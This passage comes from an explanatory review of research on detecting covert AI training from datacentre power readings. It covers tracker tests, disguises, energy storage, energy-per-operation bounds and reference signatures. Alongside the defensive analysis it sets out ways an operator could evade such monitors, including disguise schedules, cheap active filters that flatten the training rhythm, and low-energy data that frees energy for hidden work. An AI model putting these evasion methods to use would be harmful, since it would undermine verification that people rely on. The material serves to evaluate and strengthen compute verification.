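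The second version was better hidden and had much less overhead, which suggests that the search for good disguises has not gone very far. When the researchers adjusted the training settings to suit it, the overhead fell again, to 81 per cent. The range of 93 to 267 per cent therefore comes from only two schedules in one small experiment, and an operator with more time might find one with less overhead.

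It is also unclear how the amount of extra computation would change for a frontier model. The formula predicts that the first version would require 184 per cent more computation if $B_{\text{noise}}$ were 8 groups, but only 53 per cent more if it were 128. An operator whose usual batches are small compared with $B_{\text{noise}}$ would waste less computation by making some of them larger. The formula is only a rough guide, because at the measured $B_{\text{noise}}$ of 14 it predicted an increase of 163 per cent, while the measured increase was 267 per cent.

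### Adding up the evidence over a day

A disguise that hides 73 per cent of five-minute windows may still fail over a long run. But the verifier can't raise an alarm at the first flag, because even an honest operator's datacentre would produce a few flags each day. Kimpson and colleagues use a sequential test, which combines the windows as they arrive and lets the verifier stop at any time without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

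The test compares the path score of each new window with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows from an honest datacentre. If $m$ of those score at least as high, then

$$p = \frac{1+m}{5001}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

A small $p$ means an honest datacentre would rarely produce such a high score. The test multiplies the values of $e$ from all the windows so far and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

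If a window scores higher than all 5,000 honest ones, $p$ is 1/5001 and $e$ is about 35.4. A second such window brings the product to about 1,250, so the alarm can sound after ten minutes. Weaker evidence takes longer. A window with $p$ = 0.01 gives $e$ = 5, and it takes five in a row to pass 1,000. A window with $p$ above 0.25 gives $e$ below 1, which lowers the product.

The rule works like a series of bets. The verifier starts with a stake of 1, and in each window it bets the whole stake that the operator is training. If the operator is honest, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and $e$ averages 1, so the bets are fair. The chance that fair bets ever multiply the stake by 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the betting goes on. In 2,000 simulated days of honest operation, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

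The researchers then simulated 200 day-long training runs for each version of the disguise.

| Version of the disguise | Windows hidden | Extra computation | Runs caught within an hour | Within six hours | Within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 267% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 73% | 93% | 44% | 75% | 87% |

In 25 of the 26 runs that escaped (the remaining 13 per cent), the evidence did not grow on average, so this test would never have flagged them, however long it ran. The windows of the best-hidden runs looked almost the same to the tracker as those of an honest datacentre.

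The 87 per cent detection rate probably overstates the monitor's performance for another reason. The simulation gave each run a random frequency, but an operator who knows the detector would have no reason to choose one at random. The second version worked best between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz. If the frequencies were spread evenly, about 80 of the 200 runs were in that range, and if all the escapes came from those runs, about a third of them escaped.

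The tracker would detect a little more if it added up the evidence from all paths instead of judging each window only by its single best path. Kimpson and colleagues found that this change raised detection of the second version from 28 to 36 per cent of windows, and of the first from 45 to 61 per cent.

The test also becomes slower to detect training the longer it runs on an honest datacentre, which is a weakness in a permanent monitor. The product shrinks by about 18 per cent in a typical honest window, so after a day it would be around 10<sup>−24</sup>. If training started then, even the strongest possible evidence would take about an hour and a half to raise the product to 1,000, and detecting a disguised run could take far longer. The simulated runs avoided this delay because training began in the first window. A verifier could limit the delay by starting a new test every day, but each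 test would carry its own small risk of a false alarm. With 100 honest sites, there would be about one false alarm every ten days.

### From simulation to a real facility

The simulation tests whether the verifier can tell when training has taken over most of a datacentre. An operator might instead train on a tenth of its chips and serve users with the rest. When the researchers reduced the large run's share of the power to as little as 20 per cent, the tracker still detected every run. But they gave the freed power to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms, so the result doesn't show that the tracker could find a small run among a lot of inference.

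Some training may also be too slow for the tracker, which searches only between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz and so misses cycles longer than about three seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes training steps of one to ten seconds, and Choukse and colleagues report jobs whose power dips only once every few tens of seconds. Kimpson and colleagues argue that an operator who deliberately slows the rhythm needs larger batches and so wastes computation, but an operator whose runs are already slow doesn't have to make that change. The verifier could also search lower frequencies, but would need longer frames, and other equipment might cause more false alarms at those frequencies.

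The test doesn't cover training methods that don't synchronize the GPUs. Choukse and colleagues note that such methods have had drawbacks for model accuracy, which gives operators a reason to avoid them. Machinery unrelated to training can also produce a rhythm that the tracker detects, and detecting a rhythm doesn't show how much computation took place. Kimpson and colleagues address that question separately, using total energy.

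The two studies also measured different signatures. The fast probe detected the optimizer update on one GPU, while the simulated meter detected the exchange of results among many, and no published experiment has traced both signatures from the chips to a facility's meter. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on several GPUs with an external meter, but did not yet have the equipment. Public data can fill only part of the gap. The *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* from NLR, a US energy laboratory, contains measurements of training and inference at five or ten readings a second, which is fast enough for the tracker, but its profiles of whole facilities are modeled.

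## What else can imitate or mask the signature of training?

Three things can mislead a monitor that looks for the regular rise and fall in power use during training. Permitted work may resemble training, other datacentre equipment can add a similar pattern or remove the training pattern before it reaches a meter, and the monitored hardware may behave differently from the hardware on which researchers tested the monitor.

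### Permitted work that resembles training

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether classifiers that used more information than the line tracker's single score could tell training from loads that imitate it. They built three, and all three separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. They then set each classifier to a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and gave it seven other simulated loads.

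| Simulated load | Is it training? | Share classified as training |
|---|---|---|
| Full training steps that discard every update | No | 100% |
| Backward passes without weight updates | No | 97–100% |
| Non-AI program with a training-like cycle | No | 100% |
| Power controller cycling at 0.4 Hz | No | 100% |
| Inference requests arriving in regular bursts | No | 100% |
| Training mixed equally with unrelated work | Yes | 100% |
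| Training with irregular, drifting steps | Yes | 47–100% |

No power monitor can distinguish the load in the first row from training. The load performs the optimizer update and then discards the result, so its power trace is identical to that of training, even with faster sampling. On a real GPU, Kimpson's monitor also flagged every window of a run that discarded its updates. Few operators would have a reason to run such a load, but honest ones might well run programs with a regular cycle or receive requests in regular bursts.

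Scientific computing may produce regular cycles. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry study included 65 scientific computing runs, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of many interacting bodies. But the tests used at most eight GPUs, so they don't show how a monitor would classify a large simulation whose chips calculate and exchange data in sync.

Bulk inference may also imitate training. A company may run a model over millions of documents or a long list of test questions, with no users waiting for answers. Kimpson and colleagues expect such jobs to repeat synchronised forward passes and data transfers, which could give them a rhythm similar to training.

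Some services also use separate servers for reading prompts (prefill) and generating answers (decode). Prefill resembles training's forward pass. Kimpson recorded prefill on the same model of GPU that Gargiulo and Kulp had used, then applied their two published classifiers. The one trained on disguised work caught all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but it also flagged all of the prefill. The one trained only on ordinary work flagged 2.4 per cent of the prefill and missed one of the hidden runs completely. The training data for both classifiers included prefill, but from other AI models and a different measuring set-up. Training a classifier on more disguises can evidently make it more likely to flag legitimate work.

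An agreement might also permit fine-tuning, or any training below a size limit. In the simulations, fine-tuning has a slower cycle (0.3 to 0.7 Hz) and a deeper drop in power than large training runs. The tracker would detect that cycle too, so it might flag permitted work.

In reinforcement learning, which developers use widely, a model generates answers, receives scores for them and then updates its weights. The evidence has a serious gap here, because the four studies of training detection by Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson, and Kimpson and colleagues don't list reinforcement learning among their training workloads. The nearest tests alternated ordinary training with inference. Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 of these episodes, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of three seconds. When Rahman and Tajdari diluted training with 2 to 20 times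 as much inference, a classifier not trained on this disguise detected 87 per cent of it on average. A facility meter might do worse, because generation could fill most of a five-minute window. An operator could also run generation and weight updates on separate GPUs, which these tests don't cover.

Asynchronous training, in which the GPUs don't wait for one another, has had only a rough test. The last row of the table shows results for a simulation that treats it as training with irregular timing. Two classifiers caught 47 and 59 per cent of it. The third caught all of it, but also flagged every non-training load as training.

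### Equipment that adds a rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on a single A100 GPU, caused by the card's power management. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the card was idle or under constant load. The 0.40 Hz cycle that engineers in Virginia traced to datacentre workloads falls in the same range, so frequency alone can't distinguish power management from slow training.

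The strength of the oscillation may help more. Suppose each of $N$ GPUs adds a swing of $a$ watts. In synchronous training the swings rise together, but independent power controllers rise and fall at different moments and mostly cancel out. For independent swings the variances add, so the typical size of the total grows only with the square root of $N$:

$$A_{\text{training}} = Na, \qquad A_{\text{controllers}} \approx \sqrt{N}\,a.$$

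If power swings by 10 watts on each of 10,000 GPUs, training would produce a total swing of 100 kilowatts, while the controllers would produce only about 1 kilowatt because their oscillations are not synchronized. Kimpson and colleagues expect this difference but measured only one card. The controllers start to oscillate when the load varies, so a load that varies on every GPU at once might also synchronize them.

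Fluctuations from independent inference servers should partly cancel out in the same way. The facility simulation treated inference as one large server, so inference at a real site may produce a quieter background than the one the tracker was tested against. Fluctuations from a single bulk job spread across the whole cluster would not cancel out this way.

### Batteries and power smoothing

Other equipment smooths out the rhythm, often for good reasons. In a Microsoft article on their work, Choukse and colleagues say that running the company's largest AI supercomputers required stabilising the load on the utility. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) points to grid-connection requirements that would limit how strongly a datacentre's demand may oscillate. A verifier therefore can't treat smoothing as evidence of concealment, and a treaty that banned it might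 conflict with grid rules.

Operators can smooth their power draw with software alone. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that fills the pauses in training with extra work, drawing up to 800 watts, and can be turned on with one setting. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated similar filling, the tracker still detected every run. This may be because smaller training jobs in the background kept their own rhythms, so the result may not hold where one job uses nearly all the power.

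*Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) suggests delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their power swings partly cancel. That would weaken the combined rhythm of several jobs, but it can't hide a single large run.

Energy storage is a bigger problem for the verifier because it can smooth out changes in power. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power falls by 80 per cent almost instantly when the GPUs switch from calculating to communicating. The paper proposes a rack power supply that spreads such changes over 30 seconds or more. If it worked like a 30-second average, at most about 1 per cent of a one-second swing would remain.

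A faint rhythm might still be detectable. The tracker compares frequencies with one another, so if a smoother reduced them all equally, the rhythm would still stand out until its swing fell below the meter's noise. An energy store that precisely cancelled the training cycle would remove the rhythm entirely.

Such equipment needn't be expensive. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10-kilowatt prototype built from $3,500 of parts. It works with any training program without software changes. At the same price per watt, the parts for a B200 GPU drawing 1,200 watts would cost about $420. The best disguise that changed only the workload needed at least 81 per cent more computation. Storage would probably be far cheaper, even after adding installation, wear and the energy lost in each cycle.

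However, an operator could not pass off just any battery as an ordinary backup. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) notes that typical backup batteries last only minutes and aren't meant for sustained, repeated smoothing. Supercapacitors withstand very frequent charging with little wear, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), but can't replace batteries that must supply power for minutes. An operator would therefore need to explain why backup equipment charges and discharges once a second.

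### Hardware that differs from the test equipment

A monitor may also fail because the site differs from the laboratory. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) reports a measured GPU training trace that cycles about once every 20 seconds (0.05 Hz), which is too slow for the tracker.

Measuring instruments can add patterns too. Kimpson's recorder had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to sample, so they appeared in the data as false lower frequencies. These had a negligible effect during training, but on an idle GPU they may have been up to 13 times as strong as the real signal. A monitor trained to recognise idle GPUs from this data may therefore have partly learned patterns created by the recorder.

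Rahman and Tajdari say their test workloads also lacked data processing, predictive analytics and inference for many simultaneous users. A commercial datacentre may spend much of its time on such work, so its false-alarm rate could differ considerably from the one they measured.

### Electricity use at the scale of a site

A verifier looking for undeclared datacentres might start with electricity records, but a site that draws 10 megawatts could be a factory or an ordinary cloud datacentre. Even if the site is full of AI chips, its average power doesn't show whether they are training a model or serving users.

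Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect datacentres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for some 10,000 H100 GPUs. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes these datacentres from other buildings. But ordinary datacentres also need cooling, so inspectors would still have to find out what is inside.

Smaller sites are harder to find. An operator who divided 10,000 GPUs among 20 buildings would need only about half a megawatt per building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a search in which the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a full search should find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, which suggests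 that sales records can reveal more than electricity use can.

### False alarms across 10,000 GPUs

Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble on a large cluster. Suppose 10,000 GPUs do only permitted work, and a verifier classifies each one's telemetry in separate 30-second windows, or 2,880 a day. At the 3.06 per cent rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the number of false flags a day is

$$10{,}000 \times 2{,}880 \times 0.0306 \approx 881{,}000.$$

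The verifier could apply the rule from Kimpson's monitor and start an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows are flagged. If errors occur at random with probability $p$, the chance that a new alarm starts in any window is about $6p^3(1-p)^3$, or 0.016 per cent. That leaves about 4,500 alarms a day, which is still far too many to investigate.

Pooling flags across GPUs works better. Random errors would produce about 306 flags in each 30-second period, with a standard deviation of 17. A verifier who investigated only when at least 393 GPUs had flags in the same period would have less than one false alarm a year. Hidden training on 100 GPUs would add about 96 flags, usually enough to cross that threshold.

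These reductions depend on errors being random. The prefill result suggests that a classifier may instead misjudge one kind of work every time. The table compares random errors with an extreme case at the same average error rate, where 306 GPUs run work that always looks like training.

| Rule | Random errors | 306 GPUs always look like training |
|---|---|---|
| Count every flag | 881,000 flags a day | 881,000 flags a day |
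| Three of five windows | About 4,500 alarms a day | 306 alarms that never end |
| At least 393 GPUs at once | Less than one alarm a year | An alarm whenever 87 more GPUs start such work |

Waiting longer doesn't help in the second case, because the evidence against honest work keeps growing, so someone has to find out what those GPUs are doing.

Real measurements are still too short to show which case is closer to the truth. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would raise about 27,000 alarms a day. The GPU was idle for all but half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no alarms during the half hour of decode, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of six an hour.

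A single facility meter avoids testing every GPU separately. The sequential test described earlier raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Kimpson and colleagues also tried counting flagged windows, which raised two, but this rule caught fewer hidden runs and requires the verifier to decide in advance how long to observe. Both results come from simulated backgrounds. A real background that lasted for weeks could make the errors less independent.

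### Which remedies would help?

A verifier could keep a list of each facility's known equipment rhythms and ignore them, as physicists searching for gravitational waves do with rhythms from their instruments. But the verifier needs access to the hardware to make the list, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that an operator who knows the list could move its training to a listed frequency. A safer list would also record how strong each rhythm should be and when it should appear. Training hidden at the power controllers' frequency might then stand out as much stronger than $\sqrt{N}$ scaling allows.

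A second meter between the storage and the GPUs would measure the load before smoothing. Kimpson and colleagues add that a meter on the storage itself would also work, because storage that flattens the load must charge and discharge in time with the training. Extra metering seems the best answer to large shared batteries, but it is much less convenient if the storage is inside the racks. A 100-megawatt site using 10-kilowatt units like Jensen and colleagues' prototype would have about 10,000 of them to meter.

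Local calibration sets the alarm threshold from recordings of permitted work at the monitored site. It can accommodate unusual equipment, but the recordings need to cover several days. In an exploratory check, Kimpson found that a monitor calibrated on part of a single decode run flagged 29 per cent of decode on other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of that run. If the site's permitted work includes a strong rhythm, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging it may also miss training. The verifier also has to know that the recordings contain no hidden training.

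Combining sensors should help most when they measure different things. A power controller can imitate the rhythm of training, for example, but wouldn't produce the network traffic of GPUs exchanging results. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator facing several layers of monitoring must evade all of them at once. That is true only if a single layer can raise the alarm, in which case each layer adds its own false alarms. If the verifier instead requires two sensors to flag the same window, false alarms become rarer, but the operator needs to fool only one sensor. If two sensors each had a 3.06 per cent error rate and their errors were independent, both would falsely flag the same window only 0.09 per cent of the time. A current probe and a chip's power counter both respond to the GPU's power use, so their errors would probably coincide much more often.

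## How much hidden computation can a power reading fail to reveal?

A verifier who can recognise training may also need to know how much computation it involved, because rules such as the EU's depend on the number of operations used to train a model. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues ask how well a power meter can establish this. Every operation uses energy, so a given amount of energy should limit the number of operations, but the operator can change how much energy each operation uses.

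The study considers only the total energy used over a period, not the rhythms that Kimpson and colleagues tracked in their facility simulation. It examines how much undeclared work an operator could do before the total exceeded what the declared work alone might have used.

### Why the energy per operation varies

A chip computes by switching circuits between two voltages, and each switch uses energy. Let $c$ be the total capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they hold per volt), $\alpha$ the fraction of that capacitance that switches in each clock cycle, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the number of cycles per second. The switching power is $\alpha c V^2 f$. Leakage, cooling and other overhead add $P_0$.

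If the chip completes $n$ operations per cycle, its rate is $F = nf$ operations per second. Replacing $f$ with $F/n$ gives the formula for power introduced earlier:

$$P(t) = \underbrace{\frac{\alpha c V^2}{n}}_{r(t)}\,F(t) + P_0(t).$$

At a fixed voltage, the energy per operation, $r$, does not depend on the clock frequency, because a faster clock uses more power but completes proportionally more operations. The remaining influences on $r$ are the number format, the data, memory use and the voltage.

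Number format has the largest effect on the energy used per operation. Numbers with fewer bits need narrower circuits, and a chip can process more of them at once. In *Data Movement Dominates Energy Consumption*, Sze gives published estimates of 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying two 8-bit integers and 3.7 picojoules for two 32-bit floating-point numbers. On an A100 GPU, Kimpson and colleagues found that the most energy-intensive format typically used 13.5 times as much energy per operation as the least energy-intensive.

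Data values affect power draw because circuits use energy mainly when their inputs change. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same matrix multiplication on A100s with different numbers. The GPU drew about 239 watts when each matrix contained one repeated value and 398 watts when the values were random, although it ran about 4 per cent more slowly with random values. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, found power differences of up to 38 per cent with almost no change in running time, and similar trends on three generations of datacentre GPU.

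Fetching data from main memory can take far more energy than calculating with it. But large matrix multiplications use each fetched number many times, so the data's location changed the energy per operation by only 4 per cent in Kimpson and colleagues' tests. The difference would probably be larger for computations that reuse their data less.

Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control the voltage because the computing centre didn't let them fix the GPU's clock. Chips generally raise the voltage and the clock together, as *GreenLLM* (2025) explains, so slowing a chip can reduce the energy per operation. They assumed the voltage can vary by about 10 per cent either way, which changes the energy per operation by up to a factor of 1.5. A literature review, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), supports an effect of roughly that size. It reports that lowering an A100's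 power limit from 250 to 150 watts cut the energy used for inference by 33 to 35 per cent, though that energy includes overhead.

Because of these differences, the same power reading can correspond to many amounts of computation. Suppose a meter shows 300 watts, of which 80 are overhead. The other 220 watts can power 100 trillion operations a second at 2.2 picojoules per operation, or 200 trillion at 1.1 picojoules.

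### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Kimpson and colleagues measure the uncertainty with a ratio, β. It is the largest amount of hidden computation that the power reading cannot exclude, divided by the number of operations the machine could perform in the same period at full speed in the declared format. A β of 0.5 means the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to half the machine's capacity.

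Let $D$ be the number of declared operations, $X$ the number of hidden ones and $E_0$ the overhead energy. The total energy is

$$E = r_D D + r_X X + E_0.$$

The verifier knows only a range for the energy per declared operation, from $r_{\text{low}}$ to $r_{\text{high}}$, and a range for the overhead. It can't accuse an operator whose total is no higher than an honest run might produce, which is $r_{\text{high}}D$ plus the highest overhead. An operator who keeps both the declared work and the overhead as cheap as possible can spend the difference on hidden work:

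$$X \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,D + \Delta E_0}{r_X},$$

where $\Delta E_0$ is the width of the overhead range. This is the energy limit. It rises with the amount of declared work, because more declared work leaves more energy whose use the verifier can't determine.

The hidden work also has to fit on the machine. Let $u$ be the share of capacity that the declared work takes up, and $g$ the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. The capacity limit on hidden work, as a fraction of declared-format capacity, is $(1-u)g$. If the declared work fills half the period and the hidden work uses a format twice as fast, the free half can hold

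$$(1 - 0.5) \times 2 = 1,$$

or as many operations as the machine could perform in the whole period in the declared format. This is why β can exceed 1.

Spare capacity and unexplained energy each limit hidden work, and the smaller limit applies. A nearly idle machine has ample spare capacity but little unexplained energy to run hidden work, while a fully occupied machine has no spare capacity. An operator would choose the level of declared work at which the two limits are equal, and the researchers report β at that level.

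### Measurements on A100 GPUs

To get values for the formula, the researchers measured the energy used by matrix multiplications in five number formats, with six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules. If the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit floating-point numbers, a common format for AI, the range narrows to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

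The GPU's measured idle power varied across several states, from 62.9 watts before any program had started to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5 per cent error in the readings, the overhead range was 41.2 watts wide.

To estimate how much energy hidden computation would use, the researchers added increasing numbers of 8-bit multiplications to a ten-second period and measured how much the total energy rose. Dividing total energy by total operations would have overstated the energy per operation, because a GPU that is already running uses its baseline power anyway. Each additional 8-bit operation took about 0.53 picojoules, and the researchers used 0.51 to allow for statistical error.

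An A100's published peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice that many 8-bit ones. Spread over the 16-bit capacity, 41.2 watts is 0.13 picojoules per operation. The limits meet when declared work takes up 42 per cent of capacity:

$$\frac{1.09 \times 0.42 + 0.13}{0.51} \approx (1-0.42)\times 2 \approx 1.16.$$

In this worst case, the verifier can't exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared-format capacity.

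The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that declared work, hidden work and overhead can all use the least energy at the same time, and in using published speeds that the test programs did not reach. At the speeds the researchers achieved, β falls from 1.16 to 0.91. But the 1.16 leaves out nearly all the effect of changing the voltage, because the clock hardly varied during the tests. Including the assumed factor of 1.5 in the formula would raise β to between about 1.3 and 1.5, depending on which energy terms it affected. The published "worst case" is therefore not a firm upper limit on β if the operator controls the clock.

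### What a real schedule could hide

Kimpson and colleagues also tested how much of this uncertainty an operator could exploit. On another A100, they compared pairs of runs with the same number of declared operations. The honest run used data that took a lot of energy to process, then left the GPU idle. The cheating run used data that took less energy and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. It passed if its total energy was no more than three standard deviations above the average for honest runs.

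When the declared work took up 10 per cent of the machine's capacity, the cheating run hid work equal to 19 per cent of capacity. When the declared work took up 21.6 per cent, the highest share the researchers achieved, the run hid 41 per cent, well below the formula's limit of 72 per cent at that level.

The hidden operations counted in the 0.41 figure may not have been useful. They used about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. The researchers later found that 8-bit operations in a real language model used at least 2.54 picojoules each. At 2.54 picojoules per operation, the same energy would have given a figure of only about 0.09.

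An honest operator may also have less control over its data than the test assumed. A company can't fill its users' requests with zeros, and the researchers' stand-ins for realistic data took nearly as much energy to process as the most energy-intensive data. But Gregersen and colleagues suggest that developers could rearrange a model's weights to save power without changing its results, though they hadn't tested how much energy this would save.

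### How extra conditions reduce β

The researchers calculated how β would fall if the verifier knew more or could justify stronger assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of the table keeps the conditions from the rows above it.

| Added condition | What the verifier needs | β |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in 16-bit format | A way to check the declared computation | 1.16 |
| Clock speed and memory use are known | Trusted chip readings, locked clocks or another external sensor | Not calculated |
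| The declared work's energy cost is known | The original data and similar hardware on which to repeat the work | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost as much as those in a tested language model | Good reasons to exclude cheaper hidden work | 0.071 |
| The GPU is in use throughout | Good reasons to exclude the overhead of a cold GPU | 0.059 |

Verifying even the condition in the first row requires more than a meter. A verifier who can't confirm the number format has to allow for declared work that uses anywhere from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation.

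A verifier who knew the clock speed could also work out the voltage, because each chip has a set relationship between the two. The GPU could sign a report of its clock speed, the facility could lock the clocks, or an antenna might detect the frequency from outside. Kimpson and colleagues say that none of these methods is ready. They estimate that, without one, repeating the declared work would leave β at about 1, because the operator might have run the original at a different voltage.

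If the clock is known, the verifier can repeat the declared work with the same data on its own hardware and measure the energy. This nearly removes the uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses. β is 0.34 assuming the verifier's hardware and the operator's differ by 0.05 picojoules per operation, and would be about 0.54 if they differed by 0.2.

On three more A100s, the researchers' measurements agreed to within 2 or 3 per cent, but GPUs in a large cluster may vary more. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, tested more than 90 per cent of the GPUs in several large computing centres and found that the performance of nominally identical ones varied by 8 per cent on average. Energy per operation may not vary by the same amount, but the finding still gives a verifier reason to test many more cards before relying on a 3 per cent margin.

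The largest proportional fall, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about what the operator wants to hide. Multiplying zeros uses little energy but is useless, so Kimpson and colleagues measured one layer of a trained language model as it processed real text. The layer's lower-energy configuration used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. The verifier can't force hidden work to use this much energy, so it needs evidence that any hidden work worth worrying about would use at least as much. The researchers don't claim that all useful work does.

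This assumption helps even without repeated computation. When it alone is added to the first row, the formula gives a β of about 0.40, although the doubts about voltage remain. But the measured layer was processing text with finished weights rather than learning, so the measurement can't establish how much energy hidden training would use.

For training, the researchers expect an operator to use 16-bit numbers because they regard 8-bit training of a new frontier model as impractical. Restricting hidden work to 16-bit reduces β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier also repeats the declared work. The energy figure for a 16-bit operation again came from multiplying zeros, so real training would probably be harder to hide than these values suggest.

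The last condition excludes the lowest idle readings. A GPU that computes throughout the period keeps a program and data in memory, so it can't have the overhead of one that has just been switched on. This narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers β to 0.059. Overhead still accounts for about 70 per cent of what remains, and a trusted direct measurement of it would roughly halve β, to 0.030.

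### A genuine meter and a genuine job

All the values of β assume a genuine, error-free meter, but the measurements behind them came from the A100s' own energy counters, which the researchers trusted as laboratory instruments. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, found that power readings on A100 and H100 GPUs cover only a quarter of the running time. Repeated runs of one short program appeared to draw anywhere from 80 to 200 watts.

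Kimpson and colleagues reduced this problem by filling periods of about 1.5 seconds with the same repeated calculation, so that the unmeasured moments resembled the measured ones. The manufacturer doesn't document whether the energy counter has the same gaps. An external meter would avoid relying on that counter. Kimpson has used a current sensor on an H200 to identify work, but not to count operations. A meter on the building's supply would also capture cooling and power conversion, which the GPU's counter doesn't measure. Uncertainty about either would increase β.

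The other assumption is that the declared job ran. If it didn't, the operator could use all the energy allowed for that job on hidden work. In the worst-case example, the declared work took up 42 per cent of capacity. By the same formula, an operator who skipped it could run hidden 8-bit work for the entire period, or two machines' worth, without exceeding the allowed energy.

To rule this out, the verifier would have to repeat parts of the declared computation or compare it with other evidence, such as the network records proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

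### From one GPU to a cluster

Kimpson and colleagues don't extend β to several devices. In the simplest case, where the GPUs are identical and have the same range of energy use per operation, both limits grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, so β stays the same. Random differences between GPUs would partly average out, but an operator's deliberate choices would not, because the operator could use a lower voltage or data that takes less energy to process on every GPU at once.

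Real clusters are more complicated because the operator can divide declared work among different chips and number formats. How it divides the work may affect how much computation it can hide. The researchers leave open how to calculate the division that would hide the most.

Shared equipment also adds uncertainty. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that GPUs typically account for more than 70 per cent of a rack's power. If the share were 70 per cent for A100s drawing 400 watts each, the rest of the rack would draw about 171 watts per GPU. An uncertainty range with a total width of 10 per cent of that figure would add 17 watts to the overhead range and raise the lowest β from 0.059 to about 0.08. A building-level meter would also include cooling and electrical systems. These use at least a tenth of a site's load, based on *Measurement of Generative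 AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), which puts computing equipment's share at up to 90 per cent.

Even a small β allows a lot of hidden computation at this scale. If the single-GPU figures applied unchanged to 10,000 A100s, an operator could perform 10<sup>24</sup> hidden operations, the strict treaty limit mentioned earlier, in about two months at a β of 0.059, or in 11 days at 0.34.

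## How can a verifier trust the reference recordings that signatures are compared with?

Several of the checks described so far compare new readings with recordings of permitted work. The best place to make these recordings is usually the operator's own hardware, which gives the operator a chance to corrupt them.

The importance of trustworthy reference recordings depends on the method. A verifier can train a classifier on labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work, as Gargiulo and Kulp did. It can instead flag whatever differs too much from recordings of permitted work, as Kimpson's monitor does. Kimpson calls this second method a signature check.

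Scher and Thiergart proposed the signature check. They doubted that an ordinary classifier would work against a state, because the verifier would probably train it on chips and software that differ from the operator's, and because the operator could make training resemble inference. In their example, training uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20 per cent, so an operator could match inference by letting training take twice as long, a delay that a state might accept.

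One proposal is to give inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. The operator would run its most common approved workloads while inspectors confirmed what was running and recorded the power draw and other signals. Inspectors would not need to see the code again as long as later readings stayed close to these recordings. An operator hiding a training run would then have to make it look like the declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike ordinary training.

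A reference can also be a recording of training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* fitted a check to power readings from training Llama language models on a single GPU. Training runs of Qwen, another family of models, were close to the reference, while inference and the training of an image model were further away. BERT, an older kind of language model, was near the boundary. A verifier could make such recordings without the operator's help, but an operator would then only have to make training look unusual to disguise it.

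### The signature check on one GPU

Kimpson clamped a current probe to the auxiliary supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. All the AI work used a language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was generating answers (decode), reading prompts (prefill) and idling. The prohibited work was training, either undisguised or disguised in one of five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference as a second process, varying the timing of its steps, padding it, or lowering the GPU's power limit.

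Software computed 25 features of each five-second window. An isolation forest, made up of 500 decision trees, then scored how unusual each window was. Each tree splits the permitted recordings at random until the windows are separated from one another, and an unusual window ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. If $h(x)$ is the average number of splits for window $x$, and $c$ is the number expected in a random tree of the same size, the score is

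$$s(x) = 2^{-h(x)/c}.$$

A window that takes the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and one that takes half as many scores 0.71.

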